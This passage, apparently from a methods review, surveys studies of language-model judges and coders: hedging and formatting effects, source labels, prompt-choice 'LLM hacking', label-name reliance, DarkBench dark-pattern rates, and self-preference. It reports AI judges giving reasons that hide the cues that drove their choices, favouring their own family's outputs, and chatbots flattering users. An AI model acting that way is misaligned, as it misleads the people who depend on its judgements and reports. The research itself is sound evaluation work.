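Experiments on AI peer review provide direct evidence that hedging affects a model's judgement. *Style over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) used 504 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, half accepted and half rejected. Claude Opus 5 rewrote each paper in a confident and a cautious version, with instructions to preserve the results, citations and scientific claims. Hedges such as "may" and "suggests" appeared 13.6 times per 1,000 words in the cautious versions and 0.8 times in the confident ones. Six language models reviewed each version separately and gave it a score from 1 to 10.

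| Reviewer | Confident version scored higher | Cautious version scored higher | Mean scores (confident / cautious) | Accepted only if confident | Accepted only if cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 3.6 / 3.5 | 5.6% | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 4.6 / 4.2 | 21.0% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 4.7 / 4.5 | 15.1% | 10.1% |
| Gemma 3 | 52% | 9% | 7.2 / 6.7 | 0.2% | 0.0% |
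| Qwen3 VL | 36% | 10% | 8.0 / 7.7 | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| GLM 4.7 | 55% | 19% | 6.1 / 5.3 | 19.6% | 7.9% |

Every reviewer favoured the confident versions, by ratios from 1.3 to 7.0. A second pair of rewrites, in English typical of native and non-native speakers, produced no significant difference in overall scores, so rewriting itself doesn't explain the preference. All six reviewers also gave the confident versions higher marks for soundness, significance and evidence, so the effect wasn't limited to presentation.

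The models seem to penalise hedges more than they reward confidence. All six reviewers scored the cautious versions below the original papers, but only two scored the confident versions above the originals, and two others scored them below. In a follow-up with three of the reviewers, a program inserted hedges into the confident versions, and all three gave lower scores. Inserting boosters such as "clearly" into the cautious versions also lowered the scores, which is unexpected if these reviewers favour confident wording. Sentences that put "clearly" next to "may" probably read badly, and clumsy editing could also explain part of the follow-up's hedging result.

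It's also debatable whether hedging is only a matter of style. "This drug works" and "this drug may work" are different claims, so a reviewer that gives less credit for the weaker one is not necessarily biased. In one of the researchers' examples, the original states that a rewrite "should preserve the scientific content", but the confident version states that it "preserves the scientific content", which turns a requirement into a fact. On an automatic measure of factual consistency, the confident versions scored 0.965 and the cautious ones 0.895. The cautious versions' score rose to 0.935 once the researchers removed hedges and boosters, which suggests that most of the gap came from the hedging words themselves, although some changes of meaning may remain.

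In the same study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 came closest to the human reviewers' scores on the original papers, closer than individual reviewers came to each other, but it also had the strongest preference for confident versions. Macharla Vasu and colleagues warn that good agreement with people does not rule out a bias towards style. The reviewers scored only the originals, so the study doesn't show whether they would have made the same mistake.

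### Headings, lists and bold type

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) changed only the formatting. For 50 questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the same content once in markdown, with headings, lists and bold type, and once as plain prose. Five models saw each pair in both orders and chose the better version or declared a tie. The score is the share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for prose, so it ranges from −1 to 1, and 0 means no preference. The scores were 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.40 for Llama 3.3 and 0.10 for GPT-4o.

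Formatting can make an answer easier to read, so a preference for it may be reasonable. To check, Soumik and a volunteer each chose between the two versions of 30 answers, unlabeled and in random order. They picked markdown 57 percent of the time. On the same pairs, GPT-4o picked it 53 percent of the time, and the other four models picked it between 73 and 97 percent of the time.

The comparison was very small, and one of the two annotators had designed the study. They agreed on only 53 percent of the pairs, about the rate expected by chance. Soumik estimates that the human figure is uncertain by about 13 percentage points either way. Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 97 percent, is clearly above that range, but Llama, at 73 percent, is only just above it. The preference for markdown also depended on the topic. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude chose markdown every time for mathematics, but for creative writing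 Claude had no preference and Gemini had only a slight one. Soumik accepts that structure may really help readers of technical answers.

Formatting matters most when a study compares writers who format differently. People typing short chat messages rarely use headings, whereas many chatbots routinely do. If formatting affects a coder's labels, some of the measured difference in rhetoric between human and AI advisers would come from layout.

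### Who wrote it, and when

A coder often sees more than the text. In the shopping study by Salvi and colleagues, the coders could see which books were sponsored, although their prompt told them to ignore this. Two studies by some of the same researchers show why this is a risk. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories. Below each pair they added an invented label for each text, such as a date of 1950 for one and 2025 for the other, then repeated the test with the labels swapped.

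GPT-4o chose the first of two factual answers 72 percent of the time when that answer was labelled 2025, and 42 percent of the time when it was labelled 1950. The label alone caused this shift of 30 percentage points. The shift for Gemini was 16 points. Labelling one answer as an expert's and the other as from an unknown source shifted GPT-4o's choices by 18 points. The models also had to give a reason for every choice, and none of the reasons mentioned a label.

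*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) extended the design to six models and to labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. Date labels moved Claude 3 Haiku's choices between stories by 71 points, and education labels moved Qwen3-235B's by 74. Gender and ethnicity labels had little effect. Averaged over all labels and models, the shifts were larger for stories (23 points) than for factual answers (18), perhaps because "better" is harder to define for a story. The paper's date results for GPT-4o are identical to those in the 2025 study, so the two papers are probably not independent evidence about that model.

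The models' stated reasons remained a poor guide to what had influenced their choices. Most models almost never mentioned the date labels. On factual answers, Gemma 3 mentioned them in 46 percent of its reasons and Qwen3 in 57 percent, but the labels still shifted their choices by 37 and 32 points, respectively. Qwen3 also mentioned the ethnicity labels in 46 percent of its reasons, although those labels shifted its choices by only 3 points. Researchers therefore cannot tell from a model coder's explanations whether it relied on a sponsorship label.

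Using a label can be rational. A medical answer from 1950 is more likely to be out of date, so a judge that can't check the facts might reasonably consider its age. The same applies to a coder deciding whether a claim is false, but not to one deciding whether a compliment is flattery, because the compliment's date has no bearing on that.

Notes about other readers' opinions can affect scores more than tone does. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) had seven models score answers to 4,500 questions on a scale of 1 to 10, with and without added cues. Unfavourable cues lowered every model's average score, by 0.35 to 0.65 standard deviations (Cohen's d), while favourable ones had little overall effect. For Llama-3.1-8B, a note that most reviewers had found the answer unhelpful lowered scores by 1.56 points, whereas an unfavourable change of tone lowered them by only 0.07.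 The only favourable cue that clearly raised the model's scores was a claim that someone had carefully revised the answer, which raised them by about 0.8 points. A note that 92 percent of reviewers had found the answer helpful lowered them by almost half a point.

### From quality scores to tactic labels

Most of these experiments measured quality scores or preferences, and only the propaganda and forum studies examined labels for rhetoric. Together, the experiments show that wording, layout or labels irrelevant to the question can change a language model's judgement of a text, and that the model's explanation may not reveal this. A model coder reads a text and applies written instructions in much the same way, so it could have the same weakness.

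The effect sizes in these experiments do not carry over to coding. A model comparing two nearly identical texts will often settle on one of them, so a slight preference can look very large, but a coder usually sees one text at a time and has a definition to apply. The peer-review table also shows that a shift in scores need not change many yes-or-no decisions. The cautious rewrites lowered papers' scores by about half a point with Gemma 3 and slightly less with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Gemma's acceptance decisions hardly changed because its scores were far above the threshold of 4.5, whereas Claude's scores clustered around the threshold, so many of its decisions flipped. Similarly, surface wording should matter most for tactics with many borderline cases, such as weasel words.

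Even the direction of an effect is hard to predict. Hedges lower review scores, but in coding the same hedge might trigger a label for weasel words and prevent one for the illusion of validity. A cue can also be an instance of the tactic being coded. If an answer ends by claiming that 92 percent of reviewers found it helpful, a coder looking for social proof would be right to label it, and Xu and colleagues' model may have given such answers lower scores for the same reason.

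The formatting and source-label studies used models from 2024 and 2025, which are well behind the best current ones. The peer-review study used several newer models and still found a strong effect, so the problem has not disappeared as models have improved, but its size in current model coders is unknown.

### A test with paired texts

Researchers could settle the question for a particular coder by writing four versions of each text, one for each combination of the tactic being present or absent and its markers being present or absent. The two replies about HDR are two of the four. The third version would be evasive but contain none of the listed words, for example "Option B has the kind of picture that HDR buyers love." The fourth would be frank and also contain none of them, for example "Option B's listing doesn't mention HDR."

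Let $L_{11}$ be the share of texts with both tactic and markers that the coder labels as having the tactic, $L_{10}$ the share of those with the tactic alone, $L_{01}$ the share of those with the markers alone, and $L_{00}$ the share of those with neither. The average effects of the tactic and of the markers are then

$$E_{\text{tactic}} = \frac{(L_{11}-L_{01})+(L_{10}-L_{00})}{2} \qquad E_{\text{markers}} = \frac{(L_{11}-L_{10})+(L_{01}-L_{00})}{2}$$

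A perfect coder has a tactic effect of 1 and a marker effect of 0. These values are reversed for a coder that only matches words.

For a rare tactic, the difference $L_{01}-L_{00}$ does most of the damage to a comparison. Suppose two writer models are each evasive in 5 percent of their answers. Among the remaining answers, model A uses words such as "might" in 60 percent and model B in 20 percent. If the coder labels 30 percent of frank answers that contain these words and 5 percent of those that don't, false positives alone put A ahead by

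$$0.95 \times (0.60-0.20) \times (0.30-0.05) = 0.095$$

or 9.5 percentage points, although the two models are equally evasive.

People who have not seen the coder's labels need to check the versions, because an edit meant to change only the wording can change the claim, as some of the peer-review rewrites did. Researchers should also run the coder twice on unchanged texts to see how often its labels vary by chance, and include edits that leave both the tactic and the markers alone. The number of texts need not be large. If removing the markers changed the label in only six pairs, all in the same direction, a split that lopsided would occur by chance about 3 percent of the time.

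When a tactic depends on facts, it is easier to change the facts than the wording. The sentence "Option B might have HDR" is an honest hedge if the product list has no information about HDR, but evasive if Option B is listed as lacking it. A coder with access to the list should label only the second case. Because the sentence is the same in both cases, surface wording cannot explain any difference between the coder's labels.

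With flattery, researchers can run only the half of the test that keeps the wording and removes the tactic, because removing the compliment usually removes the flattery too. For example, a user could ask a chatbot to translate "What a brilliant question!" into French. A coder that labels the translation as flattery is responding to the words rather than to how they are used.

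## Changing the prompt or the coding model

Researchers can test a coder by changing the texts it reads, as with paired texts, or by coding the same texts again with another model or a reworded prompt. If the prevalence figure changes, it depends partly on the configuration, meaning the full set of coding choices, and a reader who sees only one figure can't tell how much.

### Three coders, one set of conversations

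*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 chatbots for dark patterns, a web design term for tricks that steer people against their own interests. It used 660 prompts designed to provoke six patterns: user retention (posing as the user's friend), brand bias (promoting the chatbot's own maker), sneaking (changing a text's meaning while summarising or rephrasing it), sycophancy, anthropomorphization (posing as a person) and harmful content. Three 2024 models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, each labelled the resulting 9,240 conversations. Three people also coded 1,680 examples.

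The three coders agree with people almost equally well, with overall kappas of 0.75, 0.70 and 0.71. But on average across the six patterns, Claude found the pattern in 32 percent of conversations, Gemini in 43 percent and GPT-4o in 48 percent. The paper's headline figure is 48 percent, and its breakdown by chatbot is identical to GPT-4o's. Averaging the three coders would have given 41 percent.

The published agreement statistics also make it possible to estimate how often people found each pattern. For every coder, the paper gives the overall agreement $A$, an "agreement on yes" that behaves like sensitivity (Se), and the Jaccard index (Jac), which is the number of conversations that both the coder and the people marked divided by the number that at least one of them marked. The share that people marked is then

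$$h = \frac{1-A}{\text{Se}\,(1/\text{Jac}-1)}$$

The statistics for the three coders give nearly the same overall result, between 34 and 36 percent, which suggests that this reading of "agreement on yes" is right. The table shows each coder's prevalence figure for all the conversations, with its kappa in brackets.

| Pattern | People (estimate) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
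| User retention | 67% | 49% (0.62) | 73% (0.72) | 77% (0.66) |
| Sneaking | 53% | 49% (0.56) | 66% (0.46) | 79% (0.42) |
| Harmful generation | 49% | 56% (0.98) | 50% (0.90) | 55% (0.96) |
| Anthropomorphization | 27% | 18% (0.75) | 40% (0.64) | 35% (0.69) |
| Brand bias | 14% | 15% (0.49) | 19% (0.49) | 29% (0.44) |
| Sycophancy | 8% | 4% (0.57) | 8% (0.27) | 13% (0.73) |
| All six | 35% | 32% (0.75) | 43% (0.70) | 48% (0.71) |

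The human estimates come from the smaller sample, so gaps of a few points mean little. The larger gaps show that the headline figure came from the coder that overcounted most. For sycophancy, Gemini's 8 percent matches the human figure only because its false positives happened to offset its misses. It found about a third of the cases that people had marked. GPT-4o found 87 percent of those cases and has by far the best kappa, but its prevalence figure is about 50 percent higher than the human one. If the researchers checked each pattern on its own sixth of the sample, people marked only about two dozen cases of sycophancy, so these kappas are uncertain.

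### Which comparisons survive a change of coder

The ranking of the chatbots hardly depends on the coder. With all three coders, the four Claude models have the lowest average rates, and GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B have the highest. The rank correlation between any two coders is about 0.99. The gaps between chatbots also change little. GPT-3.5 Turbo's average rate exceeds Claude 3.5 Sonnet's by 29 points when Claude or Gemini is the coder and by 31 when GPT-4o is.

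The agreement statistics suggest why. In the human-coded sample, Claude found 79 percent of the positives and wrongly labelled about 6 percent of the rest, while GPT-4o found 96 percent and wrongly labelled about 20 percent. The coders set very different thresholds, but Youden's J is between 0.73 and 0.76 for all three, so they shrink the gaps between chatbots about equally. All three therefore give nearly the same answer about which chatbot shows more of these patterns, but different estimates of how often the patterns occur.

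This stability applies to averages over six patterns and doesn't always hold for a single one. Kran and colleagues note that Mixtral 8x7B, from the French company Mistral, shows no brand bias, in contrast to Llama 3 70B, whose maker, Meta, owns several other capable models. They suggest that a less capable model may be harder to bias in this way. GPT-4o coded brand bias in 26 percent of Llama's conversations and 8 percent of Mixtral's. The rates were 7 and 5 percent with Claude as the coder, and 7 and 6 percent with Gemini, a difference of one to three conversations if each pattern has 110 prompts. In the human-coded sample, only about 40 percent of GPT-4o's labels for brand bias matched a human label, so the contrast between Llama and Mixtral may well be an artefact of the coder.

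Kran and colleagues acknowledge that some kappas are low but describe the summary statistics as consistent across coders. This is true of the order of the chatbots but not of the levels, which differ between coders by up to 16 points overall and 30 points for sneaking. Agreement on the order doesn't prove it correct, because three coders can share a weakness. Kran and colleagues also separately checked whether coders favoured chatbots from their own family.

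### How often the conclusion changes

A claim that one chatbot flatters more often than another compares how common a label is in two groups of texts. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, tested 2,361 claims of this kind. They used 37 coding tasks from 21 published datasets. One task was to decide whether a sentence in a British party manifesto is economically left-wing or right-wing. They split the texts into two groups, using either a keyword or a known feature such as the party, and checked whether the label was more common in one group.

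Eighteen models coded the texts with five to seven prompts per task, producing 13 million labels. For each hypothesis and configuration, the researchers ran the same logistic regression twice, once with human labels and once with the model's:

$$\text{logit}\,P(y=1) = \alpha + \beta x$$

Here $y$ is the label and $x$ is the group. They counted the model-based conclusion as wrong if only one set of labels, the model's or the humans', showed a significant difference, or if both did but in opposite directions.

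Baumann and colleagues call this "LLM hacking", by analogy with p-hacking, in which researchers vary an analysis until a result becomes significant. It can happen by accident. If $\hat{\theta}(\phi)$ is the conclusion from configuration $\phi$, $\theta^{*}$ the correct one and $\Phi$ the set of reasonable configurations, they define

$$\text{risk} = \mathbb{E}_{\phi\sim\Phi}\big[\mathbb{1}[\hat{\theta}(\phi)\neq\theta^{*}]\big] \qquad \text{feasibility} = \mathbb{1}\big[\exists\,\phi\in\Phi:\hat{\theta}(\phi)=\hat{\theta}'\big]$$

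where $\hat{\theta}'$ is a particular wrong conclusion. Risk is what an honest researcher faces after picking one configuration at random. Feasibility asks whether someone who wants that wrong conclusion can find any configuration that delivers it.

| Wrong conclusion | Risk with GPT-4o | Feasible with at least one configuration |
|---|---|---|
| Finds a difference that isn't there | 26% | 94.4% |
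| Misses a real difference | 32% | 98.1% |
| Finds a difference in the wrong direction | 4% | 68.3% |

The overall risk of a wrong conclusion is 31 percent for GPT-4o and about 50 percent for the smallest models, compared with 53 percent for labels assigned at random. These figures give equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference. Even when GPT-4o led to the right conclusion about a real difference, the estimated size of the difference was within 10 percent of the true value in only 2.7 percent of cases.

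Accurate coding reduced the risk of wrong conclusions but did not eliminate it. In one task, some configurations led to wrong conclusions for half of the hypotheses despite an F1 score of 0.93 (F1 combines precision and sensitivity in a score from 0 to 1). The risk varied between tasks, from 5 percent for detecting humour to over 65 percent for some models on tasks such as classifying the political ideology or the framing of tweets.

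The 31 percent is not the probability that a given published finding is wrong. About half of the hypotheses came from keyword splits that few researchers would choose to study. The measure also counts a shift from just above the 5 percent significance level to just below it as a full reversal, and false positives were most frequent close to that level, at nearly 70 percent. A second team of human coders would have reversed some of those conclusions too, but the study treats the human labels as free of error. On the other hand, the researchers had removed the texts on which human coders disagreed, so the models had easier texts to label than they would in an ordinary study of rhetoric. Errors also remained common when the difference was large, so borderline cases can't account for all of them.

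### Why prompts can matter so little and so much

In the paper, prompt choices account for less than 1 percent of the explained variation in whether a conclusion is wrong, yet a researcher could make 94.4 percent of null results look significant by choosing among models and prompts.

Part of the answer is that the regression's two prompt variables recorded only whether a prompt contained worked examples and whether its instructions were detailed or brief, not differences between paraphrases. The regression also included each configuration's F1 score, so if a better prompt reduced errors by making the labels more accurate, the regression attributed most of that improvement to the F1 score. Any share of the "explained variation" is also a share of a small amount, because the whole regression explained only 15 percent of the variation. Baumann and colleagues warn that these are not causal effects.

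Two prompts can have the same average error rate but produce errors on different hypotheses. Suppose prompt A produces a false positive for 30 of 100 null hypotheses, and prompt B for a different 30. The error rate is 30 percent with either prompt, so the choice of prompt explains none of the variation in errors. But a researcher who sees both results before choosing which to report can report a false positive for 60 of the 100.

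With more configurations the total climbs quickly. If every null hypothesis has the same false positive rate $r$ and $k$ configurations make independent errors, at least one of them finds a false difference with probability

$$1-(1-r)^{k}$$

The average false positive rate across the 18 models was about 29 percent, so eight or nine independent tries would be enough to turn 94 percent of null results into a finding. Each task had at least 90 configurations, which shows that many configurations made the same mistakes. With only the seven strongest models, the share of null results that could be turned into a finding fell to 69.7 percent. By the same calculation, the 35 or more remaining configurations were equivalent to only about four independent tries.

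The abstract's claim that "a handful of prompt paraphrases" can make virtually anything significant is a little too strong, because the 94.4 percent figure also depends on choosing among 18 models, several of them very weak. The narrower result is still serious, because readers of a paper that reports one good model and one sensible prompt can't tell whether the researchers tried others first. Baumann and colleagues, who also tested remedies that use human labels, recommend that researchers register the configuration in advance and report every combination they tried.

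### When a more accurate coder does more harm

Choosing the most accurate coder doesn't solve the problem. In a simulation in *Benchmark Illusion*, random errors did less harm than rarer systematic ones. The simulation has 10,000 patients, half of them on a new antibiotic, and an AI that reads their records for signs of a bad reaction. The drug's true effect on reactions is 1.0 on the logistic regression scale, which corresponds to reaction rates of roughly 50 percent with the drug and 30 percent without it.

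The coder with random errors is 85 percent accurate and would report rates of about 50 and 36 percent, which gives an estimate of 0.62. A second coder is 93.6 percent accurate, but it misses a quarter of the reactions among patients on the drug and only 1 percent among the others. It would report about 37 and 30 percent, and the estimate falls to 0.37. A third coder is 93.8 percent accurate but misses reactions mainly among patients who are not on the drug, and its estimate rises to 1.43. A coder of rhetoric would behave like the second one if it caught crude flattery from an old chatbot but missed smoother flattery from a new one.

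The paper then re-analyses two published studies with eight language models as coders. One was a trial of a reading programme for American schoolchildren, which had an estimated effect of 0.44 based on trained graders' scores of the pupils' essays. The models' scores all gave positive and significant estimates, but these ranged from 0.19 to 0.35. Gpt-oss-120B's scores correlated best with the graders', at 0.73, but gave only a modest effect. Gemma 3 27B's scores correlated at 0.65 and gave the estimate closest to the original.

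The other study is closer to coding rhetoric. It examined whether Russian state television credits officials with good economic news and blames others for bad news. Coders had to decide whether each news item attributed events to Russian officials, even though the attribution was often only implied. Human crowdworkers' labels showed that officials were about 24 percentage points more likely to appear in connection with good news. Some of the eight models reproduced this pattern, but two, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 2.5 72B, reversed it. Gemma and Gpt-oss-120B labeled half of the news items differently.

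The reference labels came from crowdworkers, so the two models that produced the opposite finding are not necessarily wrong. But a researcher who had used only one of them would have published that finding. Gemma came closest to the human result in the essay study, so its success on one task did not predict its performance on the other.

### Definitions and label names

A prompt usually gives the model a label name and a definition, and sometimes worked examples. In most codebooks these all lead to the same label, so a high accuracy score doesn't show which of them the model used. This matters when a codebook gives an ordinary word a special meaning. *Codebook LLMs* (Halterman and Keith, 2024) gives the example of two political science projects that both count protests, where one includes rallies in support of a person or cause and the other excludes them. A model that relies on the everyday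 meaning of "protest" will return the same labels under both codebooks, so at least one of the counts will be wrong.

Halterman and Keith tested how small open models respond to changes in a codebook for political violence in Pakistan. In one test, they added a rule that a category does not apply if the document mentions an elephant, and inserted a sentence about elephants into the document. The models had to answer correctly with and without the rule, and with and without the sentence, and they did poorly. In other tests, the researchers replaced the label names with neutral ones such as "LABEL_1" or swapped the names between definitions. Performance fell both times, so the models had been relying on the names.

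The models' mistakes also suggest that they don't reliably follow codebook definitions. One news report contained the word "rally" in its first sentence, and Mistral-7B labelled the event a rally, although the event clearly fitted the codebook's definition of a demonstration. A codebook for party manifestos excludes education from its welfare category, but the model suggested the welfare label for a sentence about education funding.

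Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, measured how strong this tendency is. They attached each definition to a different label name and recorded whether each of the model's answers matched the new pairing, the original one, or neither.

| Codebook | Mistral-7B: follows new definition | Mistral-7B: keeps original label | Llama-3.3-70B: follows new definition | Llama-3.3-70B: keeps original label |
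|---|---|---|---|---|
| US protests | 10.8% | 55.8% | 24.5% | 57.0% |
| Violence in Pakistan | 12.9% | 20.9% | 24.5% | 45.0% |
| Party manifestos | 3.2% | 30.3% | 0.0% | 49.5% |

The Llama figures are less precise because they come from a single rearrangement and 200 documents. Even so, the larger model was no more likely to give up the original labels. Training on human-coded examples made both trained models more accurate under the normal codebook, but it also made them keep the original labels more often when the definitions were rearranged.

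Worked examples had more influence than definitions. When Mistral-7B was given reassigned definitions with examples that still carried the old labels, its F1 score for the new pairing of labels and definitions was only about 0.02. When the same examples were relabelled to match, the score rose to between 0.49 and 0.70. Revising a definition halfway through a project but leaving the old examples in the prompt may therefore change the model's coding very little.

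These tests deliberately mismatch names and definitions. A person told that "rally" now means what everyone calls a riot would also make mistakes, and the models tested were small or already dated. In an ordinary codebook the name and the definition agree, so relying on the name often gives the right label. Doing so is riskiest for tactics whose technical meaning differs from the everyday one. Kran and colleagues define sycophancy as being "even slightly untruthful" to reinforce a user's echo chamber, whereas many people would use the word for any fawning answer. Replacing the names of the six patterns with neutral ones and coding the conversations again would show how much each coder's sycophancy labels depended on the name rather than the definition.

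The phrase "even slightly" could also explain some of the spread between the coders, because it sets a very low threshold that a model can apply strictly or ignore. One of the prompts for sneaking asks a chatbot to polish the sentence "Traditional news outlets are obsolete and irrelevant today." If the chatbot returns "Traditional news outlets are less relevant today", a strict coder will say the meaning has changed, while a lenient one will call it editing. Jones and colleagues' instruction to tag only clear and significant cases sets a much higher threshold. Both instructions are defensible, but they would produce very different figures for the same conversations.

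### Rewording, reordering and splitting the task

Some changes to a prompt shouldn't affect the labels. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* describes a test of several prompt versions meant to be equivalent. Swapping in synonyms moved the result by about 3 percentage points, which could be chance. Restructuring the clauses produced differences of 8 to 28 points from the other versions. A shift that large in a prevalence figure could easily exceed the difference between two writer models.

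*Global Automation Atlas* (2026) found smaller effects with a newer model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which judged whether work tasks are exposed to automation. Three paraphrases of the prompt kept every threshold and rule but changed the wording and section order. Between 84 and 89 percent of the yes-or-no labels stayed the same. If 16 percent of labels changed, a prevalence figure could move by 0 to 16 percentage points, depending on how far the changes offset one another.

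Neither test covered rhetoric, which is probably more sensitive to such changes. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) reports that results from equivalent prompts diverged most on interpretive labels, which depend more on framing and category boundaries than on facts. Labels for weasel words and misleading omissions are of this kind.

The layout of a codebook can matter as much as its content. When Halterman and Keith reorganised a protest codebook into separate fields for definitions and clarifications, Mistral-7B's F1 score rose from 0.51 to 0.65. The same change made no clear difference for party manifestos. Listing the categories in reverse or random order also changed some labels from every model they tested, although the order carries no information.

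Researchers must also decide whether to ask about one label at a time or all of them at once. Asking about one label lets the coder give it more attention, but leaves out the alternatives. Halterman and Keith point out that a model asked only about assassinations might include a drone strike, because the prompt doesn't show that the codebook has a separate category for those. Similarly, a coder asked only about flattery could count expressions of sympathy that it would have labeled "empathy" if given that option. Halterman and Keith found no gain in accuracy from asking about each label separately.

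For propaganda, asking a model to name the specific technique before the broad category usually lowered its F1 score. Stähelin, Solopova and colleagues had four models sort tweets about Russia's war on Ukraine into six broad categories (*Fine-tuning with Hierarchical Prompting for Robust Propaganda Classification Across Annotation Schemas*, 2026). One prompt asked for the category directly, and another asked for the technique first. With an established set of labels, naming the technique first cut Qwen2.5-14B's score from 0.554 to 0.192. Across the four models and two sets of labels, scores fell in seven of eight comparisons.

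The misclassified tweets suggest a reason. The models often labelled plain reporting as propaganda when it contained words such as "genocide" and "Nazi", and once a model had named a technique, it tended to stay with a propaganda category. After training on 210 labelled tweets, all four models scored better on the established labels when they named the technique first. So breaking a judgement into steps helps if the model can do the first step well, but otherwise an early mistake carries through to the final label.

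Researchers who try several configurations usually keep the one that agrees best with people. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026), which labels persuasion techniques in 6,000 AI conversations, compared three models, each with two prompts and three temperatures, a setting that controls how random the output is. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best on both tasks, at temperature 0 for AI answers and temperature 1 for Reddit comments. It's hard to see why more randomness should help only with Reddit comments. With 18 configurations and reference sets of 53 answers and 65 comments, luck could easily have decided between equally good settings. In that case the runners-up are also reasonable coders, and comparing their prevalence figures is an easy way to measure how much the choice mattered.

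### What disagreement between coders can reveal

Nakamura and colleagues are more hopeful about the differences between models. They had 13 language models and three doctoral students code 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies, using identical instructions. The models included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, which are much newer than those in the other studies of model choice. Apart from one older, weaker model, the models agreed with the students about as often as the students agreed with one another. The models disagreed with one another mostly on texts that the students also disagreed about.

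Baumann and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant correlation between human agreement on a task and the risk of a wrong conclusion. Two differences between the studies help reconcile these findings. Baumann and colleagues had removed the texts that people disagreed on, so agreement on the remaining texts was close to perfect for most tasks and varied too little for a correlation to show easily. They also compared whole tasks, whereas Nakamura and colleagues compared individual texts.

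Nakamura and colleagues propose using disagreement between models to choose which texts people should review. In *DarkBench*, GPT-4o applied roughly 1,500 more labels than Claude. Reading a hundred of the conversations they coded differently would probably show whether GPT-4o was catching subtle cases or using a lower threshold, and the researchers could then define the threshold in the codebook and code everything again. That review would miss errors that both models made, so people would also have to read some of the conversations on which the models agreed.

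## Models coding text from their own family

Kran and colleagues tested 14 chatbots for dark patterns, and 11 of them came from the same three companies as the models that coded their responses. Jones and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to code the rhetoric of GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Such pairings are a problem if the coder shows self-preference, which means judging its own output, or that of related models, more favourably than its quality warrants. Such a coder would miss flattery in a related model's answers that it would label in a competitor's, so its error rates would differ between companies.

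Suppose two companies' chatbots each flatter readers in 30 percent of their answers, and a model from one of the companies codes both. Its specificity is 0.95 throughout, but its sensitivity is 0.85 on the other company's text and 0.70 on its own family's. The prevalence equation then gives

$$q_{\text{other}} = 0.85 \times 0.30 + 0.05 \times 0.70 = 0.290 \qquad q_{\text{own}} = 0.70 \times 0.30 + 0.05 \times 0.70 = 0.245$$

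The coder's estimate is 29 percent for the competitor's chatbot and 24.5 percent for the one from its own family, although the two chatbots behave identically. If a coder from the other company had the same weakness, the ranking would be reversed.

When a tactic is rare, specificity matters more than sensitivity, so self-preference distorts a comparison between models more by preventing false positives than by causing missed cases. The coder is then more accurate on text from models in its own family than on a competitor's text, but the comparison is still distorted because false positives inflate the competitor's rate more.

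### Fewer labels or fewer tactics?

A model that finds less flattery in its own family's answers may be accurate rather than biased. Claude gave the four Claude chatbots the lowest average rates of dark patterns, but so did GPT-4o and Gemini. Research on how language models grade answers also has difficulty separating bias from accuracy, because a model that writes better answers should give them higher grades.

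One way to separate quality from bias is to ask outsiders. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, had models choose the better of two answers, one of which was their own. If $\delta$ is the true difference in quality, $b_A$ is model A's bias towards its own answer and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, their DBG score is

$$\text{DBG} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma(\delta + b_A) - \sigma(\delta)\big]$$

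In practice, this is the share of comparisons that the model awards to itself minus the share that three "gold" judges award it. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct preferred its own answers to those of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct in 52.3 percent of comparisons. The gold judges preferred Qwen's answers in 54.5 percent, so Qwen slightly underrated itself. Without the gold figure, Qwen would seem biased toward its own answers, because Llama preferred them in 50.0 percent of comparisons.

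The gold judges are also language models, and they agreed with people on only 74 of 100 pairs. The DBG score can also overstate a judge's preference for its own answers when the judge is poor. Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a tiny model, scores 41.7 percentage points, compared with 2.1 for the 14B version. But a judge that picks at random will choose its own answers in half of the comparisons. If those answers should win only 8 percent of the time, the judge will score 42 without any preference for its own work.

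*Play Favorites* uses people as the outsiders. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, collected 5,364 answers from nine models, had trained raters score them for qualities such as helpfulness and completeness, and had the same nine models score them too. They then fitted the regression

$$\tilde{S}_{idmj} = \alpha + \delta_j + \beta_j S_{idm} + \gamma_j\,\mathbf{1}[m=j] + \lambda_{F(j)}\,\mathbf{1}[m \neq j,\ F(m)=F(j)] + \eta_d + \epsilon_{idmj}$$

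Here $\tilde{S}$ is the score that judge $j$ gives model $m$'s answer to prompt $i$ on quality $d$, and $S$ is the human score for the same answer. The term $\delta_j$ captures how leniently the judge scores all models, and $\beta_j$ captures how closely its scores follow the human scores. The term $\gamma_j$ is the extra score the judge gives its own answers, and $\lambda$ is the extra score it gives answers from other models in its family. The remaining terms are a constant, an adjustment for each quality and random error.

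The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet inflated the scores of their own outputs. Two older Claude models barely did so, and Llama 3 8B underrated its own outputs, especially for faithfulness to the source text. GPT and Claude judges also inflated scores for other models in their own families, whereas Llama and Mistral judges did not. The inflation was small, at around 0.02 on a scale where most average scores lay between 0.90 and 1.0, but a gap of that size could determine whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o ranked higher.

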